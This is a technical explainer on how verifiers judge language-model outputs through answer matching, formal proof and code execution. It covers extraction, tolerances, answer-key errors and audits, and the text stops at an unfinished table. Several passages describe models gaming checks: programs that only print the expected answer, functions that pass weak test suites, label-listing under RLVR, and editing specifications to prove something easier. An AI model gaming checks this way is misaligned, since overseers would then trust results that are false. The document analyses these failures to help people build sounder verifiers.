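# Checking whether a language model's output is correct: answer matching, formal proof and program execution

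## What a verifier decides, and three ways to decide it

A verifier is a procedure that takes a language model's output and accepts it, rejects it or fails to return a verdict. The output may be a number at the end of a page of reasoning, a mathematical proof or a program. Developers and researchers use verifiers because models produce answers much faster than people can grade them. Three kinds of check are common in mathematics and programming. Answer matching extracts the final answer from an output and compares it with a reference answer that somebody has already supplied. Proof checking takes a proof written in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean and passes it to the kernel, the small trusted part of the software that checks each step. Program execution runs the submitted code, usually on a test suite, a finite set of inputs with the behaviour expected on each. Language models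 can also judge other models' outputs, but then somebody has to check the judge. These three checks are appealing partly because they can work without a model as judge.

### Errors, missing verdicts and coverage

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. A verifier is sound if it has no false positives and complete if it has no false negatives. Either property is easy to get alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

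Complexity theorists use "soundness" and "completeness" in a slightly different sense. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat a language model agent as a prover that has to convince a verifier of some claim. Their verifier is sound if no prover, however powerful, can make it accept a false claim except with a small probability, which their benchmark caps at 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. Unlike an error rate measured on a sample of ordinary outputs, this guarantee covers outputs deliberately sought out to fool the verifier. Their completeness is weaker than the definition above, because it requires only that some prover could convince the verifier of each true claim with high probability. The verifier may still reject other correct proofs of the same claim.

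*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, defines the false positive rate as the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate as the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Even when the false positive rate is low, a large share of the accepted outputs can be wrong if the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a model produces 20 correct outputs and 380 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts all the correct outputs and 5% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 20 correct outputs and 19 wrong ones, so almost half of what it accepts is wrong.

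Sometimes a verifier returns no verdict because a program runs out of time or an answer extractor finds nothing to compare. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of verifiers written by language models, counts explicit rejections separately from other failures to accept. Of 1,566 correct test cases, the verifiers written by GPT-5.1 explicitly failed 871 and gave neither a pass nor a fail on another 90. A pipeline that scores a missing verdict as zero treats it as a rejection, which is a false negative if the output was correct.

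A verifier's coverage is the share of tasks on which it can give a verdict. A verifier is universal if it covers every task, and none of the three checks does. Coverage has other meanings in related work. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of inputs on which a model commits to an answer instead of abstaining. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses it for the share of problems that at least one of several samples solves. In programming, test coverage is the share of a program's behaviour that its tests exercise.

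### What people do with a verdict

The simplest use of a verifier is to score a benchmark by running the model on a set of tasks and reporting the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks scores about 56 if the verifier rejects a tenth of the correct outputs and accepts a twentieth of the wrong ones. These errors would not change the expected ranking of models if the error rates were the same for every model, but the rates may differ. For example, if the answer key has 0.5 and the verifier requires an exact text match, a model that writes 1/2 is marked wrong. A benchmark built around a verifier also contains only tasks that the verifier can judge, which limits what the score shows about the model.

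A developer can also draw many samples for one task and keep one that the verifier accepts. If each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *k* samples include a correct one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* gives this as roughly 1 − e^(−*pk*), which approaches 1 as *k* grows. With a perfect verifier, the developer finds a correct sample whenever there is one. Majority voting among the samples needs no verifier, but its accuracy stops improving as *k* grows, because a plausible wrong answer can be the most frequent one.

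When a verifier is used to select among samples, false negatives do little harm as long as it accepts some correct sample, but false positives do more harm the longer the search runs. In a toy experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier judged four-instruction arithmetic programs by counting their tokens instead of running them. Its soundness score fell to 0.64 with 16 candidates and to 0.13 with 2,048, whereas a sound verifier would score 1.00 with any number of candidates. The verifier was shallow by design, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about serious verifiers, but with any unsound verifier, each further candidate is another chance to hit one of its mistakes.

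In training, the model, called the policy, produces several outputs for a task. The verifier gives each output a reward of one or zero, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded outputs more likely. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in its *Tülu 3* announcement of 21 November 2024. RLVR replaces the reward model used in earlier training, a network that learns to predict which outputs people prefer, with a function that checks the answer. The practice is older than the name, and Ai2 itself described RLVR as a simpler form of existing work on bootstrapping a model's reasoning and on learning from code execution.

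A false positive in training makes the policy more likely to produce similar wrong outputs, and a false negative pushes it away from a correct one. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors the policy can learn to trigger do much more damage than random errors, which mostly slow learning.

Training also suffers from reward sparsity when a verifier, even a sound one, accepts so few sampled outputs that the policy receives little or no signal. Common algorithms compare each output with the others for the same task, so a group of outputs that all fail or all pass gives no learning signal, as Luo and colleagues note. If a policy solves a task once in a hundred tries, every output in a group of eight will fail about 92 per cent of the time.

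### One problem, three checks

An example task is "find the smallest positive integer *n* for which *n*² + *n* + 41 is not prime". Euler gave the formula in a brief remark at the end of a letter to Johann Bernoulli III (Heffernan, Lord and MacHale, *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited*). For *n* = 1, 2, 3 the values are 43, 47 and 53, and they stay prime through *n* = 39, which gives 1601 (On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, *A202018*). For *n* = 40 the value is 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41² = 1681, which is not prime, so the answer is 40.

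In answer matching, the verifier compares the final answer in the model's output with the reference answer, here 40. A pass shows that the two numbers are equal, so the model's answer is correct if the reference is. It doesn't show how the model reached that answer, since a guess of 40 or a page of false algebra ending in 40 would also pass.

Proof checking starts from a formalisation, a translation of the problem into a statement that the proof assistant can check. Here the statement has two parts, that 40² + 40 + 41 is not prime and that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every *n* from 1 to 39. The first part can be proved with a witness, an object whose required property anyone can check directly. The factor 41 is a witness, since 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41 × 41. The second part takes more work but is finite. None of the 39 values exceeds 1601, so a composite one would have a prime factor no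 larger than 40, and there are twelve such primes, from 2 to 37. Dividing each of the 39 values by each of the twelve primes gives 468 remainders, none of which is zero, so all 39 values are prime.

When the kernel accepts the finished proof, both halves follow from the axioms of the system. A bare guess of 40 fails, as does a program that only prints 40, because neither contains a proof. However, the formal statement already includes the number 40. If the person who set the task put it there, a pass shows that the model could prove the answer but doesn't show that it could find it.

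For program execution, the model submits code that tests whether *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping at the first *n* for which it is not. The code prints 40. The run establishes only that this program printed 40 on this machine. It follows that 40 is the smallest such *n* only if the loop visits every *n* in order and the primality test is correct, and the printed number is not evidence of either. If both conditions hold, the run settles the problem, because the search checked all 39 earlier cases.

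However, a verifier often only compares the program's output with the expected answer, 40. This is answer matching applied to a program's output, so a program that only prints 40 passes.

A better test suite would test a function that takes a constant *c* and returns the smallest positive *n* for which *n*² + *n* + *c* is not prime. The right answer is 40 for *c* = 41, 16 for *c* = 17 and 10 for *c* = 11, so a function that always returns 40 now fails. A function that returns *c* − 1 passes all three tests but is still wrong, because for *c* = 7 it returns 6, and the right answer is 1, since 1 + 1 + 7 = 9.

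### When the task changes

Suppose the task is "prove that no non-constant integer polynomial gives only primes", a theorem that MathWorld's *Prime-Generating Polynomial* credits to Goldbach. There is no short answer to match. A program can search one polynomial for a composite value, but no finite run can check all of the infinitely many polynomials.

One short argument covers them all. Let *f* be such a polynomial and suppose that *f*(1) is a prime *p*. For every positive integer *k*, *f*(1 + *kp*) differs from *f*(1) by a multiple of *p*, so *p* divides *f*(1 + *kp*). If all these values were prime, they would all equal *p*, which is impossible because a non-constant polynomial cannot take the same value infinitely often. For Euler's polynomial, *f*(1) = 43 and *f*(44) = 2021 = 43 × 47.

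A proof assistant can check this argument once someone has written it out formally. The result depends on the formal statement. If the statement omits the condition "non-constant", it is false, because the constant polynomial 7 gives only primes. No submission can then pass, not even a correct proof of the intended theorem.

There are endlessly many correct answers to "Write a sorting function", so comparing a submission's text with one accepted solution would reject nearly all of them. Graders usually run tests instead. The test suite calls the function on some lists and checks the outputs, so passing shows only that the outputs for those lists met the checks. The function may still fail on lists with repeated numbers if no test list has any. The checks can also be too weak. If they cover only whether the output is in order, a function that always returns an empty list passes, so the suite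 must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input.

Programs can also be checked by proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses verifiers that turn a program, its specification and some annotations into logical conditions, which an automatic solver tries to prove. If the specification for the sorting function required the output to be in order and contain the same elements as the input, a pass would cover every list, not only those in a test suite. A model that could change the specification might pass by proving something easier, so the paper freezes and audits the specification.

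### What each check takes on trust

Anyone who relies on a verdict also relies on something the verifier did not examine, which in answer matching is the key. Euler preferred to write his polynomial as *n*² − *n* + 41, whose first composite value comes at *n* = 41. If someone mistakenly enters 41 in the key for *n*² + *n* + 41, where the correct answer is 40, the verifier makes both kinds of error, rejecting every correct answer and accepting any model that makes the same mistake.

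A proof checker judges an answer against the formal statement of the problem. Suppose that statement omits the requirement that the formula's value be prime for *n* = 1 to 39, and lets the model choose any *n* for which the value is not prime. The kernel would then correctly accept proofs for 41, 44 and 49 as well as 40, because the statement no longer requires the smallest *n*. OEIS's *A007634* lists those three numbers as the next places where the formula fails. *Grading the Graders* (2026) finds the same gap in a scheme that checks a model's reasoning step by step in Lean. The kernel checks the proofs, but a language model generates the statements, and nothing checks that they cover every case.

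The result of program execution depends on the tests and on the environment, meaning the machine, the time limit, and the barriers that stop submitted code from altering the tests. Gupta and Joshi list four points where errors enter training: wrong references, faulty answer extraction or configuration, the checker itself, and access that lets submitted code alter the tests.

In every failure that *Grading the Graders* catalogues, the fault lay in what the verdict was based on, not in the judging. One verifier handled all 42 of its unit cases correctly, but the model under test then gave it the wrong subproblems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic checking still relies on human judgement, through the answer or test suite attached to each task.

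A policy can collect an undeserved reward without tricking the checker. The function that returns *c* − 1 is rewarded if the test suite omits *c* = 7, even when the interpreter works perfectly. This is a problem for an early belief about RLVR, that its rewards are hard to game. Gupta and Joshi attribute the belief to, among others, the work on DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that popularised RLVR, and the work on PRIME, another training method, which calls exact matching unhackable. They also describe a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal which argues that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. The belief is partly right, because confident prose may sway a human grader or a learned reward model but has no effect on a kernel.

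## Matching a final answer: extraction, normalisation and comparison

A model's output is usually a page of text with the answer somewhere in it, so the developer asks the model to mark its final answer. The verifier then extracts the marked text, rewrites it in a standard notation and compares it with the reference answer. A mistake at any step can change the verdict.

### Getting an answer to compare

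Developers often ask the model to put its final answer inside `\boxed{...}`, a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language models use for formulas. Whether the model complies depends on the instruction and the limit on output length. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, made 390 calls to a small model on 65 problems, limiting each output to 32 tokens (pieces of words). When the instruction let the model continue its derivation, no call returned a valid final answer. When the instruction asked for only the answer on a single line, all 390 outputs had the right format and a program could parse 389 of them. These counts cover only the format of the answers, many of which may have been wrong.

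In a collection of 800 problems used in the same paper, 201 first attempts had no answer that the parser could read. Of these, 198 had reached the 1,024-token limit, so a higher limit might help. The other three gave their answer in notation that the parser did not support, which a better parser would help with.

NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing verifiers, recommends extracting the last marked answer, since earlier ones may hold intermediate results. It also recommends counting braces to find where the answer ends. A search that stops at the first closing brace would read `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` as `\frac{1`, so a correct answer of one half would fail.

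A strict extractor misses answers that appear without the expected marker, while a lenient one finds more of them but sometimes picks up the wrong text. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source library for grading mathematical answers, tries search patterns in order from most specific to most general. Its documentation advises against combining the pattern for multiple-choice letters with the others, because the search often finds a stray A, B, C or D in the prose. Accepting a match with any of several extracted candidates would be even more lenient and would let a model pass by listing guesses.

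These choices affect published scores. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift results on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, by up to 10 points. Hugging Face reports a MATH score of 13.3% under its own library, 12.9% under an evaluator from Qwen and 8.0% under a third that it calls Harness. Hugging Face presents the highest score as a sign of accuracy, but a matcher that accepted wrong answers would also raise scores.

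### Normalising the notation

Normalisation removes differences that should not affect the verdict, such as extra spaces or different LaTeX commands for the same fraction. The developer has to decide which differences to remove. NVIDIA's guide includes a routine for short text answers that converts them to lower case and deletes punctuation and articles, so "The Nile." matches "nile". That routine is unsuitable for mathematics, because deleting punctuation turns −5 into 5 and 3.14 into 314.

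Math-Verify converts 10% to 0.1, "x = 1" to 1 and "10 cm" to 10. Dropping the unit lets a correct answer match a reference that has no unit, but 10 cm then matches 10 m. The library can also repair malformed LaTeX. Hugging Face recommends turning this repair off when the result is used as a training reward, so that correct answers in malformed LaTeX are marked wrong and the model learns to write valid LaTeX.

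Normalisation code also changes over time. Inspect Evals' *MATH*, a public implementation of the benchmark, offers three ways to score an answer: simple text rules, the computer algebra library SymPy, and a grader model. In May 2026 its maintainers corrected how the code handles single dollar signs and a LaTeX command for a space. Identical outputs could therefore get different scores before and after the correction.

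### Comparing by string, by number or by algebra

The simplest comparison checks whether the two normalised strings are identical. It is fast and rarely accepts a wrong answer unless normalisation has deleted something that mattered. It suits multiple-choice letters but fails when a correct answer can take several forms. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which seven islands each have treasure with probability 1/5, and the task is to find the probability that exactly four do. The reference answer is 448/15625. String comparison rejected a model's answer of 0.028672, which is exactly the same number.

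On 500 MATH problems, Cai and colleagues' rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Those 52 are 10.4% of all the outputs, so the checker rejected more than 10.4% of the correct answers unless all 500 outputs were correct.

A numerical comparison accepts any answer within some tolerance of the reference, so it can accept 0.333333 for 1/3. It also accepts wrong answers that are close enough.

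A computer algebra system can check whether two formulas are equal. It parses both answers into expressions, subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. This can show that *x*(*x* + 1) and *x*² + *x* are equal, which a string comparison would miss. Some expressions take very long to simplify, so NVIDIA advises running the check with a time limit. Math-Verify tries quicker methods first, starting with a string comparison and moving on to numerical and algebraic comparison only if needed.

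Even a checker that judges mathematical equality perfectly can accept an output that doesn't answer the question. If the task is to compute 17 × 23, the output "17 × 23" passes because it equals the reference, 391. Math-Verify guards against one case of this. If the reference is the interval (1, 2), it rejects the equivalent inequality 1 < *x* < 2 by default, so that a model asked to solve an inequality can't pass by copying it from the question. This default also rejects correct solutions that the model wrote as inequalities.

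### Why no program can decide every equality

Faster computers would not remove the need for time limits. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether the expression equals zero for all values of *x*. The class contains every expression built from *x*, the rational numbers, π and the natural logarithm of 2 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and applying the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero everywhere, so no program can decide equality for all such expressions either.

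The proof turns questions about whole numbers into questions about formulas. By 1970 mathematicians had shown that no program can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation with integer coefficients, *P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = 0, has a solution in integers. Since sin(π*x*) is zero exactly when *x* is an integer, the expression

*P*² + sin²(π*x*₁) + … + sin²(π*x*ₙ)

is zero exactly at the integer solutions. A longer construction along these lines gives a formula *G* in one variable that is negative somewhere if the equation has an integer solution and nowhere if it has none. The formula |*G*| − *G* is then zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no integer solution. A program that could always recognise a formula equal to zero would therefore settle every such equation, which is impossible.

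Many useful matchers are still possible despite the theorem. A program can always decide whether two polynomials with rational coefficients are equal by expanding both and comparing the coefficients. The theorem also concerns formulas that contain a variable, so it doesn't rule out a method for plain numbers such as √2 + √3.

For other formulas, a program can often prove that two are equal by simplifying them, or disprove it by finding a value of *x* at which they differ. Close numerical agreement does not prove equality. For example, *e* raised to the power π√163 differs from the integer 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, but it is not an integer. A program that can neither prove nor disprove an equality should return no verdict.

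### An audit with rewritten answers

In practice, matchers fail on much easier cases. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used verifiers by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning, such as by adding a full stop after 1/2 or leaving a fraction unreduced. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is a false negative, so nobody has to judge whether the answer was right. To find false positives, Xin also changed the meaning of answers, such as by adding one to a number.

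The audit applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Xin generated 2,000 of the answers, mainly because real collections contain very few sets and intervals, and took the rest from MATH and two other collections of mathematics problems. Some transformations test conventions rather than mathematics, such as whether a verifier reads an answer inside a box. Xin reported those results separately and scored each verifier only on notations its developers say it handles.

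Each check ran with a five-second limit, and Xin recorded crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. Otherwise a verifier that crashed on every wrong answer would seem to have rejected them all.

| Verifier | Equivalent answers tested | Accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Cascade of string, number and SymPy checks | 31,266 | 87.3% | 12.7% |
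| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 31,266 | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression extraction | 22,953 | 53.8% | 0% |

The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer. Its only failures were answers it could not parse, including every set and every unreduced fraction. The string normaliser always returned a verdict, and its only failures were equivalent answers that it rejected. A developer could therefore improve the cascade by working on its parser, and the normaliser by writing better rules for deciding when two strings mean the same thing.

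The four verifiers in Xin's comparison were scored on different numbers of answers because they are stated to support different notations, although Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread on identical inputs. If all four are scored on all 31,266 rewritten answers, Xin's counts give a range of about 42% to 87%. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of these answers. More than a third of the disagreements involve LaTeX fractions, which the plain-expression configuration is not stated to support. The disagreement is still a serious problem for anyone comparing published scores, because papers seldom state which configuration they used.

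For Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Hugging Face had earlier reported that an evaluator accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and had blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin concludes that most failures have a simpler cause that is easier to fix. However, the 93.0% depends heavily on the mix of tests, since about half of the rewritten answers differed only in whitespace or punctuation. This configuration rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but the audit included far fewer sets.

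The audit may also be unfair to Math-Verify. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the library uses both kinds of extraction by default and finds LaTeX only inside markers such as dollar signs. Xin tested the two kinds separately and called the LaTeX one the default. The results are not error rates on real outputs, because models do not produce the 43 kinds of rewriting equally often.

### A tolerance that accepts wrong integers

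The cascade had a different fault when Xin tested it on wrong answers. It accepted all 206 answers that were off by one from a reference of 10,000 or more, but none of the 1,081 that were off by one from a smaller reference. The overall error rate on these answers, 16.0%, does not show this threshold.

The cause is a relative tolerance of 0.0001. The numerical check accepts an answer if

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|.

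With a reference of 10,000 the margin is 1, so 10,001 passes. With a reference of 9,999 the margin is 0.9999, so 10,000 fails. With a reference of one million the margin is 100, so 201 integers pass, only one of which is correct. Being off by one is a typical mistake in counting problems, and the verifier would reward it whenever the reference is at least 10,000, even though the problem is meant to catch it.

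A smaller tolerance still accepts some wrong answers. NVIDIA's sample code uses a relative tolerance of one in a million, so 1,000,001 passes against 1,000,000. It also accepts any difference of up to 0.000001, so 0 passes against a reference of 0.0000005. NVIDIA warns against a universal tolerance and recommends choosing one for each task.

If the answer and the reference are both integers, the verifier should compare them exactly, with no tolerance, so that 10,001 fails against 10,000. That result must be final, because a cascade normally passes a failed comparison to the next method, which here would be the numerical check that accepts 10,001. The program must also store the numbers as integers, because the usual floating-point format cannot distinguish 9,007,199,254,740,993 from the integer just below it.

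The same idea works for fractions and finite decimals. Two fractions *a*/*b* and *c*/*d* are equal exactly when *ad* = *bc*. In the treasure problem, 448/15,625 equals 0.028672, or 28,672/1,000,000, because 448 × 1,000,000 and 28,672 × 15,625 are both 448,000,000. An exact comparison therefore accepts the answer that the string comparison rejected. The developer needs a tolerance only where the task allows rounding, and the task should specify how much.

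### Correct answers among the rejections

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for false negatives in real model outputs. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and graded the results with Prime Verifier, a rule-based matcher from the PRIME project. The matcher rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two larger language models then reviewed these rejected responses. Both models accepted about 87,000 of them (38.5%), and only these were counted as correct.

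A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. That supports the labels on responses that both models accepted, but it can't show how many correct responses the two models missed.

The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, not of the correct ones, so it isn't the false negative rate. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses. If nearly all the responses outside the rejected group were correct, the false negative rate was about 10%. It was higher if many of them were wrong or had no boxed answer. This fits the measurements Gupta and Joshi collected. In mathematics, rule-based matchers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. On general science questions, the matchers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

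Differences in wording were the most common cause of false negatives in Xu and colleagues' data. For example, the reference was "any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting came second and mathematical notation third, such as when the reference gave an interval and the model gave an inequality. Some of their examples are debatable. They accept 85.71 when the reference is 600/7, and 1.3% when it is 1.27%, but a teacher who had asked for an exact value would reject 85.71.

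Their remedy, TinyV, is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that reviews only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. Given the question, the reference answer and the model's final answer, it decides whether the final answer is correct. Prime Verifier, which takes little compute, still does most of the checking, and they measured only 6% extra computing time in training. They also report better results from training with TinyV.

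TinyV never reviews accepted answers, so it can't correct false positives, but it can add new ones. About 139,000 of the rejected answers in the study were not counted as correct. If the small model accepted 5% of those by mistake, it would add nearly 7,000 false positives while recovering up to 87,000 correct answers. That may be worthwhile in mathematics, but it weakens the rule-based matcher's protection against persuasive wrong answers.

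### Auditing a matcher

A developer can combine these methods to test a matcher before relying on it:

1. Record the library, its version and all extraction settings, since each can change the verdicts.
2. Run every reference answer against itself. Any failure is a fault in the matcher or in the way the developer calls it.
3. Rewrite the references without changing their meaning, using forms that the model actually produces. Add full stops, line breaks, boxes and units, convert fractions to decimals, and reorder sets. Count rejections and missing verdicts separately for each kind of change.
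4. Make small changes that do alter the meaning. Add one to integers of every size, flip signs, change units and remove an element from a set. The matcher should reject all of these.
5. Test outputs with no answer, with several marked answers and with broken notation, and check that the extractor does what the developer intended.
6. Run the matcher on real outputs, and have people check random samples of both the rejections and the acceptances.

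Estimating the false negative rate from the samples in the last step takes some arithmetic. Suppose the matcher accepts 6,000 outputs and rejects 4,000, and a person finds that 30 of 200 sampled rejections were correct. That suggests about 600 of the 4,000 rejected outputs were correct. If all 6,000 accepted outputs were also correct, the matcher rejected about 600 of 6,600 correct outputs, a false negative rate of about 9%.

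False positives are harder to find by sampling because they are usually rare. If a person checks 300 random acceptances and finds no wrong answers, up to about 1% of all acceptances could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. A sample of that size could easily miss a fault that affects only integers above 10,000, so the deliberate tests in step 4 are also needed.

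## What a matching answer leaves unchecked

Even a perfect matcher shows only that the output's final answer matches the answer key. The model may have guessed or used faulty reasoning, and the key itself may be wrong.

### The arithmetic of guessing

A blind guess at a multiple-choice question is right one time in four with four options and one time in ten with ten. Suppose a model answers a share *s* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses evenly among *m* options on the rest. Its expected score is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*m*. A score of 70% on four-option questions then means the model answered 60% correctly without guessing, since 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, and one in seven of its accepted answers was a guess. If the model can often rule out two of the four options, its guesses on those questions are right half the time, and the formula overstates the share it answered without guessing.

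The chance of guessing an integer answer correctly depends on the problem. In the AIME, an American school competition that many benchmarks use, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a uniformly random guess is right one time in a thousand. But when a problem asks how many solutions an equation has, the answer is often a number such as 0, 1 or 2, and a model that guesses one of those is right far more often.

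A match is also weaker evidence of a proper solution when the model rarely solves the problem. If the model solves the problem properly with probability *s*, and otherwise matches by luck with probability *g*, the share of its matches that come from proper solutions is *s*/(*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*).

| Chance of a lucky match | Model solves 1 in 2 | Model solves 1 in 20 | Model solves 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
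| 1 in 4 (four options) | 80% earned | 17% earned | 4% earned |
| 1 in 10 (ten options, or a one-digit number) | 91% earned | 34% earned | 9% earned |
| 1 in 1,000 (three-digit number) | 99.9% earned | 98% earned | 91% earned |

On a four-option question that the model can rarely solve, nearly every match is a lucky guess. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because lucky matches accumulate as fast as matches from solving the question. Eight blind guesses at such a question include at least one match about 90% of the time.

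A model can almost never guess an open answer, such as a formula or a large number, at random, but it can reach one by working out a few small cases and extrapolating. For example, a task might ask how many regions a circle is divided into when straight lines join every pair of *n* points on it and no three lines meet at one point inside it. For *n* = 1 to 5 the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A model that assumes the number always doubles gets the correct answer, 16, for five points, but gets 32 for six points, where the correct answer is 31. If the task asks about five points, the matcher accepts the model's answer even though the doubling rule is wrong.

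### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One way to find out how often this happens is to grade the argument as well as the answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts mark language models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for full proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points and every other model less than 5%. At the time, leading models were doing very well on MathArena, the same research group's site for testing models on new competitions, most of which had numerical answers. The gap suggests that some correct answers rest on bad reasoning, but part of it exists because olympiad problems are harder than most numerical ones.

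*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) graded the same solutions on both their final answers and their reasoning. Its benchmark, IneqMath, turns olympiad inequalities into problems with a short answer, such as finding the best constant for which an inequality holds. One language model judges the final answer, and four others each check the steps for one kind of flaw: generalising from special cases, gaps in the logic, unjustified approximation or miscalculation. A solution passes only if all five judges accept it. Grok 3 mini had the largest drop, with 71.5% of its final answers right but only 6% of its solutions accepted.

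Errors by the judges could account for some of that drop, since a solution fails if any of the four step judges rejects it. If each judge wrongly rejected 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, about 19% of sound solutions would fail. For such errors to explain the whole drop from 71.5% to 6%, each judge would have to reject about 46% of sound solutions. Most of the flaws are therefore probably real, but the judges apply the standard of a proof, and a model asked only for the best constant could reasonably find it by testing special cases.

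Training on final answers can encourage such shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that requires a general rule but checks only the labels the rule gives to particular examples. Models trained with RLVR often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

The low proof scores came from early-2025 models. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an experimental system had scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with human graders marking the written proofs. Better models less often reach a right answer through a bad argument, but answer matching still cannot detect when they do.

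### When the answer is all that matters

Some tasks require only the right answer. An engineer who needs the value of an integral can use it regardless of how the model found it, and anyone who needs a factor of a large number can confirm it by division. Gupta and Joshi leave it to the designer to decide whether the reasoning matters. They count a right answer from flawed steps as a false positive only if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning.

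The reply works as long as somebody knows that the answer is right. The engineer usually has no answer key, and relies on the model because its answers matched the key on other problems. But the model may have used a method that happened to work on those problems and fails on others, as the doubling rule fails beyond five points. So the reasoning matters even to someone who only wants answers, unless they can check the answer directly.

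Developers can ask the same question with different numbers to test whether a method was just lucky, without reading the model's arguments. A model that guesses among four options has about one chance in a thousand of getting five independent variants all right. For the circle problem, the variants must include a case with six or more points, because the doubling rule gives the right answer for every smaller case. If the task is to prove something, the model has to produce a valid argument, and no set of matching answers can replace it.

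### Errors in the key

An answer key can be wrong or incomplete, for example when a problem has two solutions and the key lists only one. In the measurements Gupta and Joshi collect, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning. In a sample of tasks that require turning an ordinary question into a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

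The study of these database tasks also collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad training labels, and found that 16.4% of them were correct. The correct ones had been rejected because the answer key was incomplete or the equivalence check failed. The 16.4% is a share of the rejected answers, so the share of faulty keys was probably much lower. These rates come from very different kinds of reference answer, and none is a typical error rate for short numerical answers.

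Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If a model errs on 3% of the problems and the key is independently wrong on another 3%, about half of the answers marked wrong are correct. A perfect model would score 97%, and a higher score would mean that a model had matched some of the key's wrong entries, perhaps because the benchmark was in its training data or because it makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key.

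Checking every entry by hand is expensive, so a developer can begin with the suspicious ones:

1. Run several strong models from different developers and flag each problem on which most of them agree on an answer that differs from the key.
2. Have a person solve each flagged problem without seeing the key or the models' answers, and have a second person settle any disagreement. Where a short program or a direct substitution can test the answer, use that as well.
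3. Correct the key, add any further answers that should count, and remove problems whose wording allows several readings.
4. Do the same for a random sample of the problems that nobody flagged, because models can share a mistake with the key.
5. Publish the corrected key as a new version and rescore every model on it.

Skipping the fourth step would bias the scores, because a developer who reviews only the problems a model failed will correct the errors that hurt that model but not the ones that helped it.

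### Language models as graders

Rules for comparing strings and formulas cannot match "sodium chloride" to "NaCl" unless somebody has written down that they name the same thing. A language model used as a grader often can, by checking whether the response means the same as the reference answer, given the question. This extends matching to free text, so a benchmark doesn't have to be multiple choice.

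Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They removed the options from questions in two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, had models answer in their own words, and had people grade the responses. Recent model graders that had the reference answer, even small ones, agreed with the human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scores and model graders without the reference both agreed poorly with the human graders. The format also changed the ranking of several models. The researchers found that models can often pick the correct option from clues in the options alone, without seeing the question, so multiple-choice scores can reflect these clues as well as the lucky guesses calculated above.

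*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests graders directly. It contains 1,000 questions whose reference answers are divided equally among numbers, expressions, multiple choice and short text. Each question is paired with one correct and one incorrect response. At least two people labelled every response, and a third settled disagreements.

| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Short text | All |
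|---|---|---|---|---|---|
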